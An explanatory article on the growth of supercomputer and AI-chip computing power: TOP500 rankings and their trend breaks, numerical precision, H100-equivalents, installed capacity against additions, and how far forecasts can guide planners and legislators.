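# The growth of supercomputing and AI hardware, and whether it can be planned around

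## What is counted, and what a planner needs from a forecast

A supercomputer is a computer far faster than the general-purpose machines of its day. Governments and universities have bought them since the early 1960s for arithmetic-heavy work such as weather forecasting and simulating nuclear weapons. The CDC 6600, which the American engineer Seymour Cray finished in 1964, did about 3 million arithmetic operations a second. LineShine, a Chinese machine that led the TOP500 (2026) ranking in November 2026, does about 2.2 billion billion, some 700 billion times as many. Since about 2019, the large campuses of specialised chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models have grown even faster than supercomputers. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on examples.

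Growth by a constant factor makes a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis rises by multiples of ten, and parts of the history of supercomputing and AI hardware look very straight. People use such trends to plan. A utility decides how large a power line to run to a campus that will open in four years, and a legislator writes into a statute the amount of computing above which an AI model falls under special rules. Whether they can rely on the trend depends on which quantity is measured, because several quantities are called computing power and they grow at different rates. It also depends on how wrong the forecast can be before the plan fails.

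### Operations, precision and speed

The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition, multiplication or other arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Speed is the number of these operations per second, or FLOP/s. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

A number's precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of some 500 AI machines, compares choosing a precision to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. Lower precision needs less memory and less work, so the same chip can do many more operations per second. Scientific simulation mostly uses 64 bits, since small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. AI training tolerates much lower precision. Developers moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s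 and now seem to be moving to 8.

It also matters whether a speed was measured or only calculated. Peak speed is calculated by adding up the theoretical maximum speeds of all the machine's processors. Sustained speed is the speed the machine achieves on an actual task, and it varies greatly with the task. TOP500 (2026) ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and lists the peak beside the result. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test, whose scores appear in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), uses memory so heavily that processors spend most of their time waiting for data. HPL-MxP also solves linear equations, but lets the machine do much of the work at lower precision. The table gives the scores of LineShine and of El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score comes from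 HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, an article on an earlier list.

| Measure (exaflop/s) | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, 64-bit | 2.736 | 2.821 |
| HPL, 64-bit | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPCG, 64-bit | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision | 7.92 | 16.7 |

El Capitan still has the higher peak speed. LineShine beats it on HPL because it sustains about 80% of its peak, as TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) notes, while El Capitan sustains 64%. On HPCG, which HotHardware considers a good stand-in for common scientific and engineering work, both machines score about 1% of what they do on HPL. At mixed precision, El Capitan is twice as fast as LineShine. LineShine has only general-purpose processors and drops to fourth place.

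A 64-bit score and an 8-bit score therefore cannot go on one chart, and no single conversion factor works for every machine. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar HPL scores, at 0.56 and 0.44 exaflop/s. At 8 bits, Pilz and colleagues put them at 29 and 4.3 exaflop/s. Fugaku's 8-bit figure is eight times its 64-bit peak, which is the ratio of the bit widths. Eagle's is about 34 times its 64-bit peak, because its chips contain circuits dedicated to low-precision matrix arithmetic and Fugaku's do not. A chart that followed the HPL record up to Eagle and then switched to 8-bit figures would show a jump of more than thirtyfold with no new machine behind it. At 1.45× a year, the pace of the top-ranked machine between 1994 and 2023, a real increase of that size takes more than nine years.

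Even a chart limited to AI machines needs to measure them all at the same numerical precision. Pilz and colleagues plot 16-bit speed. Some machines of the early 2020s also had faster 8-bit circuits, but hardly anyone yet trained models in 8 bits, so rating each machine by its fastest format would have made these look more powerful than they were in practice. The researchers concede that their measure misses what companies gained by moving to lower precision.

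### Chips, machines and the H100 as a unit

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel matrix arithmetic that AI models consist of. In Pilz and colleagues' working definition, it handles low-precision formats, has dedicated matrix units, and is paired with memory fast enough to keep those units busy. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are examples. Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of such chips on one contiguous campus that can train a large model and, when it starts up, has at least 1% of the leading machine's speed. The threshold rises with the leader's speed, so when leading speeds grow by 2.5× a year, a machine as fast as one year's leader would not qualify if it started up a little over five years later.

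Chips differ so much that a bare count means little. The research institute Epoch AI therefore measures them in H100-equivalents, named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's table of quarterly shipments, an A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and an H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China, counts as 0.15.

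The unit has the weakness of all peak figures, and it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter most for inference (running a model after it has been trained). In November 2026 the institute introduced an index that includes them, and it immediately showed a different growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models use tools to carry out long tasks, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. H100-equivalents remain the most useful single figure for raw arithmetic, but they would have badly misled a planner who wanted to know how much work AI systems can do for their users.

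Two products connect chips to machines and machines to models:

machine speed = number of chips × speed per chip

training compute = machine speed × share of peak achieved × duration

In March 2025, Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, for a combined peak of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve 40% of peak on average. A hypothetical 100-day run on all of Colossus would therefore perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. This total is the model's training compute, which measures the amount of work done rather than the speed.

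Because these quantities are multiplied together, their growth factors multiply too. Chip numbers and speed per chip in the leading machines each rose by about 1.6× a year, and 1.6 × 1.6 gives roughly the 2.5× at which the machines grew. The leading company-owned machines, measured at their fastest precision, grew by 3.0× a year, and training runs lengthened by 1.4× a year. If the share of peak stayed constant, training compute should have grown by 4.2× a year, the figure Pilz and colleagues cite. Splitting a trend shows which part of it can last. At 1.4× a year, a 100-day run would become longer than a year within four years, so developers cannot keep lengthening runs at this rate for long, whatever happens to hardware.

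### Rates of growth, and totals against additions

A quantity that grows by a factor g each year stands at g^t times its first value after t years. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Multiple after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45× (top-ranked machine, HPL) | 22 months | 4.4 |
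| 2.5× (leading AI supercomputers) | 9 months | 39 |
| 3.3× (all AI chips in place worldwide) | 7 months | 119 |

The last of these rates describes installed capacity, which is all the computing power in place at a given date. Capacity added during a period grows at its own rate, and confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make with these data. For example, an industry might add 1 unit of capacity in its first year, 6 in its second, and 2.5 times the previous year's addition in each year after that.

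| Year | Added | Growth of additions | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6× | 7 | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |

Someone who watched only the total would report a slowdown between the third year and the fourth, even though purchases had kept growing at the same rate. The jump in the second year still raises the total's growth factor, which will fall towards 2.5 as the early years become a smaller share of the total. Watching only the total can also lead someone to miss a real slowdown. If additions stayed at 37.5, the total would still rise by 1.6× in the fifth year, so installed capacity would show healthy growth even though orders were flat.

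The numbers in the example are modeled on real ones. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown at about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the world's stock tripled and new capacity was 2.7 times that of the year before. So headlines of 3.3× and 2.5× can both be right, if the first describes the total stock and the second describes additions. A grid operator needs the total because every installed chip draws power, while a chip factory needs the additions because they determine its orders.

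Sales figures also overstate how many chips are in use, because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The gap is large because the stock triples every year, so much of it was sold recently. Epoch AI's sales figures also include chips that owners have since retired, which makes little difference while growth is this fast but would matter more if it slowed.

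### How good a forecast has to be

A hardware forecast should be judged against the decision it informs. Growth is predictable enough for a decision if the forecast's likely error over the decision's lead time is smaller than the error the planner can tolerate. Lead time is the interval between committing to a piece of capacity and being able to use it. For a legislator who sets a number in a statute, the equivalent is the time until someone amends it. The tolerable error may differ by direction. For example, a company that has secured too little electricity leaves expensive chips idle, while one with too much may be able to sell the surplus.

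Lead time matters because errors in the assumed growth rate compound. If a planner assumes growth of 2× a year and the true rate is 2.5×, the plan is short by a factor of 1.25 after one year, which most projects could absorb. After four years, planned capacity is 16 times the starting level and actual capacity is 39 times, a 2.4-fold error. After ten years the error is more than ninefold. In general, the error factor is the ratio of the two growth rates raised to the power of the number of years.

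The same arithmetic can be solved for the planner's horizon. If the yearly growth rate may be off by a factor of 1.25, a buyer who can tolerate an error of a factor of 1.5 can plan ln 1.5 / ln 1.25 years ahead, or about 22 months. A buyer who can tolerate a factor of three can plan nearly five years ahead. A contract that lets the buyer scale an order up or down raises this tolerance, so it may help a plan as much as a better forecast would.

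The starting point is uncertain as well as the rate. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales estimates run about 1.5-fold either way from the middle value. An error in the starting point doesn't grow over time, but it multiplies with the others, so a 1.5-fold error there and a 2.4-fold error from misjudging the rate combine to 3.6-fold. Pilz and colleagues give their 2.5× growth rate a 90% interval of 2.4× to 2.7×, which over four years compounds to growth of anywhere from 33 to 53 times. That interval describes only how well a line fits the machines of 2019 to 2025. The rate itself may change, and they call their own extrapolation to 2030 simplistic. The rate did change for new capacity. A forecaster who extended the 6× pace of 2023 for two more years would have expected additions to grow 36-fold, but they grew at 2.5× a year, or about sixfold in total.

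Some decisions depend more on a date than on a quantity, and for these the same error in forecast capacity matters less when growth is fast. Suppose a planner expects capacity to double every year, and so to rise sixteenfold in four years. If the true rate is 2.5× a year, the sixteenfold rise takes only about three years, and capacity after four years is 2.4 times the forecast. That error would ruin the design of a substation, but an official who wants rules in force before machines reach a given size would be off by only one year. At the HPL ranking's growth rate of 1.45× a year, the same 2.4-fold error corresponds to nearly two and a half years.

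## The public ranking of supercomputers since 1993

The TOP500 has tracked large computers with a single test for longer than any other record. According to TOP500, the list began in June 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, and its editors have published an edition every June and November since. It is therefore the best source on how long a hardware trend can last and what happens when it ends. But it includes only machines whose owners chose to enter them, and few companies that train AI models enter theirs.

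### Voluntary entries and a single test

From the mid-1980s, Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim opened his yearly conference with a count of the world's supercomputers. By the end of the decade the machines differed so much in size that the count meant little. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that the list's editors instead fixed its length at 500, because they knew they could find at least that many qualifying systems. They ranked the systems by measured speed rather than by vendors' estimates, which were often outlandish, with some for machines that did not work or did not exist. The editors chose Linpack, the program behind today's HPL, mainly because it had the most results on record. Its main rival, a suite called the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, could have ranked at most 40% of the systems.

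To enter, an owner runs HPL and submits the score. The owner can enlarge the set of equations until it fills the machine's memory, so the same test suits machines of very different sizes. The score is the number of operations divided by the running time, with the number of operations calculated from the problem's size by a fixed formula. The formula assumes the original algorithm, so the rules restrict mathematical shortcuts, and the list therefore reflects hardware but not better algorithms. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) points out that owners measure and report their own scores with almost no independent checks.

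Strohmaier and colleagues checked whether growth in HPL scores matches growth in useful work. They compared the top machine of each year from 1993 to 2014 with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific applications. The speed of the winning applications grew 1.85-fold a year and HPL scores grew 1.89-fold, and the winners ran on average at about half the top HPL speed. The match is weaker for work that moves a lot of data. Benhari and colleagues report that between November 2018 and November 2022 the best HPL score rose 7.7-fold, the best HPCG score 5.5-fold, and the record for searching a large network of linked points 3.3-fold.

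### Three series and their breaks

Each edition gives the speed of the fastest machine, the speed of the 500th, which is the threshold for entry, and the combined speed of all 500. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) gives the values for 1993 and 2018 in the table below. The later values come from TOP500 (2020), *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). A gigaflop/s is 10^9 operations per second and a teraflop/s is 10^12.

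| Edition | First machine | 500th machine | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 0.42 gigaflop/s | 1.17 teraflop/s |
| June 2018 | 122 petaflop/s | 0.72 petaflop/s | 1.21 exaflop/s |
| November 2020 | 442 petaflop/s | 1.32 petaflop/s | 2.43 exaflop/s |
| November 2025 | 1,809 petaflop/s | 2.57 petaflop/s | 14.99 exaflop/s |
| June 2026 | 2,198 petaflop/s | 2.66 petaflop/s | 18.74 exaflop/s |
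| November 2026 | 2,198 petaflop/s | 2.86 petaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s |

Over the first 25 years all three series grew more than a millionfold, averaging between 1.74× and 1.79× a year, but the pace varied widely. In the next table, the rates for the 500th machine up to 2015 come from Strohmaier and colleagues, and the others are calculated from values on the lists. One of those values, the sum of 250 petaflop/s in November 2013, comes from eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2014).

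| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | June 1993 – June 2013 | 1.94× | 13 months |
| First machine | June 2013 – November 2026 | 1.36× | 27 months |
| Sum | June 1993 – November 2013 | 1.82× | 14 months |
| Sum | November 2013 – November 2026 | 1.40× | 25 months |
| 500th machine | 1993 – 2008 | 1.91× | 13 months |
| 500th machine | 2008 – mid-2015 | 1.55× | 19 months |
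| 500th machine | mid-2015 – November 2020 | 1.47× | 22 months |
| 500th machine | November 2020 – November 2026 | 1.14× | 65 months |

Strohmaier's slides show two separate breaks in the slowdown that people often date loosely to 2008–2013. The speed of the 500th machine fell below its earlier trend in June 2008, and the combined speed of all 500 machines did so in June 2013. Neither break was easy to see at the time. According to The Next Platform (2019), the 500th machine missed its expected speed only very slightly in June 2008, and observers noticed some years later, when the curve had visibly flattened. The list's editors reacted faster to the second break. By June 2014 they were calling the growth of the whole list a historical low, according to The Register (2014).

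Missing such a break can lead to a large forecasting error. A forecaster who in November 2013 extended the sum's past growth of 1.82× a year to November 2026 would have expected about 620 exaflop/s. The actual figure is 19.57 exaflop/s, so the forecast would have been about 32 times too high, even though it was based on twenty years of data that fit a straight line very well.

The performance of the top-ranked machine is a poor guide to when growth changed, because it rises only when someone builds a new record holder. Benhari and colleagues put its growth at 13-fold in the four years to November 2014, 4.2-fold in the next four and 7.7-fold in the four after that. In the four years to November 2026 it doubled. The list's total performance grew much more smoothly over the same periods, by 7.1-fold, 4.6-fold, 3.4-fold and 4.0-fold.

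The rate of 1.45× a year given earlier for the top-ranked machine between 1994 and 2023 needs correcting. It comes from Benhari and colleagues, who report that HPL performance doubled every 1.87 years on average, or about 1.45× a year, but do not say that the figure applies to the top machine or to those years. The top machine's score rose from 59.7 gigaflop/s in 1993 to 1.194 exaflop/s in 2023, a factor of 20 million in thirty years. That is 1.75× a year, or a doubling every 15 months. At 1.45× a year, it would have grown only about 68,000-fold. Growth on the list since 2013 has been much closer to the lower rate, so using that rate causes less error in a projection of the coming years than in a history.

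Comparisons with Moore's law have caused similar confusion. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) has the list's total performance falling below Moore's law after 2013, while *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) finds that growth since then fits it exactly. They probably disagree because they define Moore's law differently. The TOP500's editors take it to mean a doubling every 18 months, or 1.59× a year, while Benhari and colleagues use a doubling every two years, or 1.41× a year. Growth of 1.40× a year is well below the first rate and almost identical to the second.

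### Why growth slowed

The TOP500's editors attributed the slowdown in growth after 2008 mostly to buyers adding fewer processors. Strohmaier and colleagues took the new machines in each edition, left out those with accelerators (chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do parallel arithmetic alongside an ordinary processor) and split the growth of the rest into two factors. HPL performance per processor rose by a steady 1.45× a year in both periods, while the number of processors per machine rose by 1.29× a year until 2008 and by only 1.07× afterwards. Multiplied together, these give 1.87× a year before 2008 and 1.55× after, close to the growth of the 500th machine in each period. At the earlier rate, machines became about a thousand times faster in eleven years. At the later rate, they would become about a hundred times faster in the same time.

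Four years later, in the talk that The Next Platform reported, Strohmaier now attributed the slowdown to processors. He traced it to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule by which smaller transistors could run faster without drawing more power. The rule stopped holding between 2005 and 2007, and chipmakers turned to putting more cores, each a small processor in its own right, on every chip. This is consistent with the earlier data because HPL spreads well over many cores and most other software does not. A processor's HPL score could keep rising at the old rate while its buyer got less benefit than before. A company with less reason to upgrade would buy a smaller machine or put off buying one. Nobody has checked this against purchase records, but it would explain why growth slowed first at the bottom of the list, where commercial buyers are common.

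Public funding explains why the largest machines kept improving at the old rate until 2013. Government laboratories have fairly stable yearly budgets. In Strohmaier's account, when a new machine no longer offered the improvement they were used to, they saved for another year or two and bought a proportionally larger one. Because the largest machines dominate the list's total performance, this kept the total growing at its old rate for five years. The laboratories could not keep waiting longer between purchases, because researchers also needed more memory and faster connections. The recession that began in 2007 also seemed at first to be a possible cause of the slowdown, but growth stayed low long after it had ended.

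Rising demand for electricity was also a problem. Feldman notes that the highest power draw of any machine on the list rose about ninefold in the ten years to 2017. A center that outgrows its building's power supply has to put up a new building, wait for more efficient chips or send some of its work to a cloud provider, and each of these slows the list's growth.

When supercomputers are replaced less often, the performance needed to make the list rises more slowly, because it rises only when new machines push older ones off the bottom. Until about 2012, some 190 of the 500 machines were new in each edition, enough to replace the whole list in 16 months. *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* (2025) puts the average at 48 over the two years before its publication, and at that rate a full replacement takes more than five years.

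### The editions of 2026

In June 2026 LineShine entered the list in first place. It was the first Chinese machine to lead since 2017, and it brought the number of exascale systems (at least one exaflop/s on HPL) to five. The others are El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora in the United States and JUPITER Booster in Germany. The top ten did not change in November. Only 27 machines were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin".

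The sum rose by 31% from November 2025 to November 2026, to 19.57 exaflop/s. Most of that growth came in the June edition, which added 25%, while the November edition added 4.4%. Annualized, the November increase would be about 9%, by far the slowest growth in the list's history, but a single half-year is a poor basis for an annual rate. The year's measured growth also depended heavily on one Chinese center's decision to submit a score for LineShine, which accounted for nearly three-fifths of the June increase. Without LineShine, the sum would have grown by 16% over the year.

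The sum is this sensitive because the ten fastest machines now account for half of it. Of the 0.83 exaflop/s that the November edition added, Tom's Hardware attributes 0.34 to South Korea's Hanggang, the largest newcomer. Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, added another 0.22, the score reported in The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Further down the ranking, the machine in 50th place was 12% faster than the one in that place in June, while the 100th was 4% faster and the 500th 7% faster.

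Benhari and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that machines would not stay on the list much longer than they already did. About 100 machines a year had joined since 2020, which implied a working life of around five years, roughly the usual life of a supercomputer. At 27 newcomers per twice-yearly edition, replacing the whole list would take over nine years. Either owners are keeping machines well beyond their usual life, or they are replacing them without submitting the new ones to the TOP500.

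### Machines that never appear

There is good evidence that many owners keep their machines off the list. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China is known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer takes part. According to TechSpot (2026), China withdrew its most capable machines in 2023, when relations with the United States worsened. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that boycott the list.

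The share of supercomputers missing from the list has varied widely, which distorts the growth rates calculated from it as well as the totals. The number of Chinese systems rose from 37 in July 2015 to 109 in November 2015, according to eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends*. New construction can hardly account for a tripling in four months, so much of the increase must have come from owners starting to submit existing or already planned systems. The 500th machine's speed rose by about a quarter over the same four months. By June 2018 China had 41% of the list, or about 205 systems. It had 30 in June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 in November, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

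China's withdrawal must have lowered the entry threshold, but it explains only part of the recent slowdown at the bottom of the list. For a rough, generous estimate of its effect, suppose that China had kept its 205 systems, and that the 175 missing in June 2026 were all fast enough to rank well above the threshold. The 500th place would then have gone to a machine that actually ranked around 325th. Otus, a German machine in 313th place, scored 4.66 petaflop/s, against 2.66 for the real 500th. Even at Otus's speed, the threshold would have grown by only 1.26× a year since June 2018, compared with the recorded 1.18× and with 1.55× a year in 2008–2015.

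Withheld machines affect the top of the list more, because a single one can shift the date of a record by years. The date of LineShine's debut depended on a decision to publish as much as on an advance in engineering. The Express Tribune (2026) cites experts who thought the ranking might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's place in the AI race.

For AI hardware, the larger gap in the list is commercial machines. Benhari and colleagues consider the early lists fairly exhaustive, but write that most machines of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, have been missing in the past decade. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception. Its 8-bit peak of 29 exaflop/s implies that it contains about 14,500 H100 chips. If xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 similar chips in March 2025, had matched Eagle's HPL speed per chip,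 it would have scored nearly 8 exaflop/s, about three and a half times LineShine's score and two-fifths of the combined score of the November 2026 list. A machine that size would probably be somewhat less efficient, but its speed per chip would have to fall by more than two-thirds before it scored below LineShine.

AI machines that enter the list tend to rank low relative to their capability, because HPL tests 64-bit arithmetic. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from Nvidia's newer B200 chips, ranked 21st on HPL in June 2026 but seventh on the mixed-precision test, where its score was 24 times as high. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), Lux has a peak of 0.317 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 20 exaflop/s in 8-bit, 63 times as high. As chip designers devote more of each chip to low-precision circuits, HPL will measure less of the performance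 that buyers of AI chips pay for.

### The AI boom as an explanation

ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the TOP500's editors attribute the stagnation of November 2026 to hyperscalers, which are buying so many chips and so much memory that other customers struggle to get any. The editors say technical progress has not slowed. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and conclude that growth "has indeed shifted toward AI factories".

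The companies have bought on an enormous scale, but it is less clear that this slowed the list, because both of the large breaks in its growth came years before the AI building boom. In November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, the editors already reported a flattening growth curve and the fewest new entries since 1993. Growth over the past year does not stand out either. The sum rose by 31% in the year to November 2026, compared with 23% in the year to November 2014. The 500th machine gained 11% in the year to November 2026, a little under its average of 14% a year since 2020.

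The new development in 2026 is a drop in turnover, from 45 newcomers in November 2025 to 27 a year later. A hardware shortage may well be the cause, since scarce memory and chips would delay deliveries to the mid-sized centers that supply most new entries. But this is a single observation, and there are other possible explanations. The editors say the next change at the top depends on when the next generation of large systems is ready, and Oak Ridge expects its next leading machine, Discovery, only in 2028. Similar lulls have happened before. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* describes buyers who delayed spending in the years before the first exascale machines, waiting for better technology. Continued Chinese withdrawal and declining interest among owners, which ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) noted three years earlier, would also produce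 a low count. The list doesn't include prices or order dates, which would show whether centers tried to buy and failed.

For planners, the list's 31%, let alone its 9%, is therefore not a reliable sign that AI hardware is slowing, because most of that hardware is not on the list and the rest is measured at the wrong precision. The ranking is more useful as a record of how long such trends last. The performance of the 500th machine stayed on trend for fifteen years and the list's total performance for twenty, and neither set of data showed beforehand that its trend was about to end. The clearest early sign for the total was the slowdown in the 500th machine five years before, among buyers who had less money and less reason to wait. AI supercomputers have grown 2.5× a year in data that begin in 2019, so their trend has not yet lasted half as long as the 500th machine's did. Whether it has a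 comparable early indicator depends on the sources of its growth, of which the speed of individual chips has the longest separate record.

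## What datasets of individual chips show

For about four decades, processors got faster because engineers kept shrinking transistors, the millions or billions of electrical switches that make up a chip's arithmetic circuits. Moore's law, which Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 and revised in 1975, is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974, is that smaller transistors can switch faster on a lower voltage, so a chip packed with more of them gets no hotter. The 18-month doubling that the TOP500's editors call Moore's law is a doubling of speed, which depended on both Moore's law and Dennard scaling.

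### Why clocks stopped rising

The power that a transistor draws as it switches is

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

In a typical new generation, engineers shrank each side of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length, so twice as many fitted in the same area. The capacitance of each transistor (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt) also fell to 0.7 of its former value. If the voltage fell by the same factor and the clock rate (the number of steps the chip takes per second) rose 1.4-fold, each transistor drew half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4), and power per unit of area stayed the same. The table compares this with two cases in which the voltage no longer falls.

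| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, rising clock | Fixed voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Voltage | 0.7× | 1× | 1× |
| Clock rate | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 0.7× |
| Power per area | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

Around 2005 the voltage stopped falling, at roughly one volt, because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor switches too slowly. But a transistor below its threshold still lets a little current through, and at room temperature each tenfold cut in that current takes at least 60 millivolts, however small the transistor is. A threshold of 0.3 volts can therefore cut the current by a factor of 100,000 at best, and a threshold of 0.18 volts by only 1,000. With hundreds of millions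 of transistors on a chip, leakage used a large share of the power, and insulating layers a few atoms thick leaked as well. Because designers could no longer lower the voltage, continuing to raise the clock speed would have doubled the heat per square millimeter with each generation.

Designers instead spent the extra transistors on more parallel arithmetic units, which also use power more efficiently. If a designer slows a core by 20% and can then lower its voltage by 15%, the core draws 0.8 × 0.85², or 58%, of its former power. Two such cores draw 16% more power than the original and do up to 60% more work, but only if the work splits into independent pieces. Drawing the pixels of an image and multiplying matrices both split this way, which is how the graphics processing unit (GPU) became the standard AI chip.

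Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of each year's best Nvidia chip rose 1.69× a year from 2007 to 2025, only a little more slowly than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. But over the same period, the launch price rose 1.23× a year and rated power rose from 171 to 1,100 watts.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

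The best-known breakdown of these gains into factors comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who presented it at Hot Chips, a yearly conference of chip engineers. His slides, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), show single-chip inference speed rising from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. A later version on the US National Academies website extends the series to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. Dividing each factor in the later version by the same factor in the earlier one shows how much it contributed to the step from the H100 to the B200.

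| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | H100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 2× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 1× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4.8× |

The largest factor comes from using fewer bits. The K20X figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and the H100 figure for 8-bit, so the chart mixes precisions in the same way that made Eagle look thirty times faster than its HPL score. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, which would explain how using a quarter of the bits gave a 16-fold gain. The B200 figure uses 4-bit numbers. Halving that twice more would leave a single bit, and models lose accuracy well before that. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that gains from lower precision can continue, and calculate that counting them nearly doubles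 the apparent rate of progress.

Complex instructions save energy by reducing the overhead of fetching each instruction, decoding it and collecting the numbers it applies to. Slides from a talk to the ACM, a society of computer scientists, put the energy of one 16-bit multiply-and-add at 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead can easily use more energy than the arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units called Tensor Cores. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, which spread the overhead over 64 multiply-and-adds per clock cycle. The 12.5-fold gain can't have come from a feature of the H100 alone, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* says it did, because the whole step from the A100 to the H100 was 3.2-fold. Once the overhead is small there is little left to save, and the factor was the same in both versions of the slide.

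Sparsity support doubles a chip's peak speed by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's hardware can do this only when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero, so a model that doesn't fit the pattern runs no faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave this doubling out of their main results.

Smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 2.5 in a decade, although Moore's law would allow 32 times as many of them on a chip. Unless voltage falls, a designer can use more transistors only as fast as the power per operation falls. The factors are not fully separate, because the matrix units are built from the transistors that shrinking made available. Manufacturers can still shrink transistors, but the gains are small and do not come with every new chip. Dally's slides list four manufacturing processes for the seven chips from the K20X to the H100, and the process change from the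 H100 to the B200 added only about 1.2×.

The doubling in die size needs the most care to interpret. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the optical equipment that prints it limits its size. By the early 2020s Nvidia's dies were close to that limit, so in the B200 it joined two of them with a fast link and sold the package as one chip. Designers can do the same with four or eight dies, but each die adds its own cost and power draw. Joining dies therefore raises speed per chip but adds very little speed per unit of silicon, per dollar or per watt. If packages keep growing, some of the growth that used to appear in the number of chips will appear in speed per chip instead.

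Without number formats and sparsity, the first column comes to 31-fold in ten years, or 1.41× a year, compared with 2× a year for the headline figure. The gains were also uneven. Speed rose between 1.7-fold and 5.9-fold from one chip in Dally's series to the next, with the largest increase when matrix units arrived. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt reports Dally's view that each new processor now requires new inventions, whereas earlier engineers could rely on the physics of smaller chips. If Dally is right, the trend reflects a series of successful projects, and forecasters have less reason to expect it to continue than they had when one physical process drove progress.

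### Growth rates in the datasets

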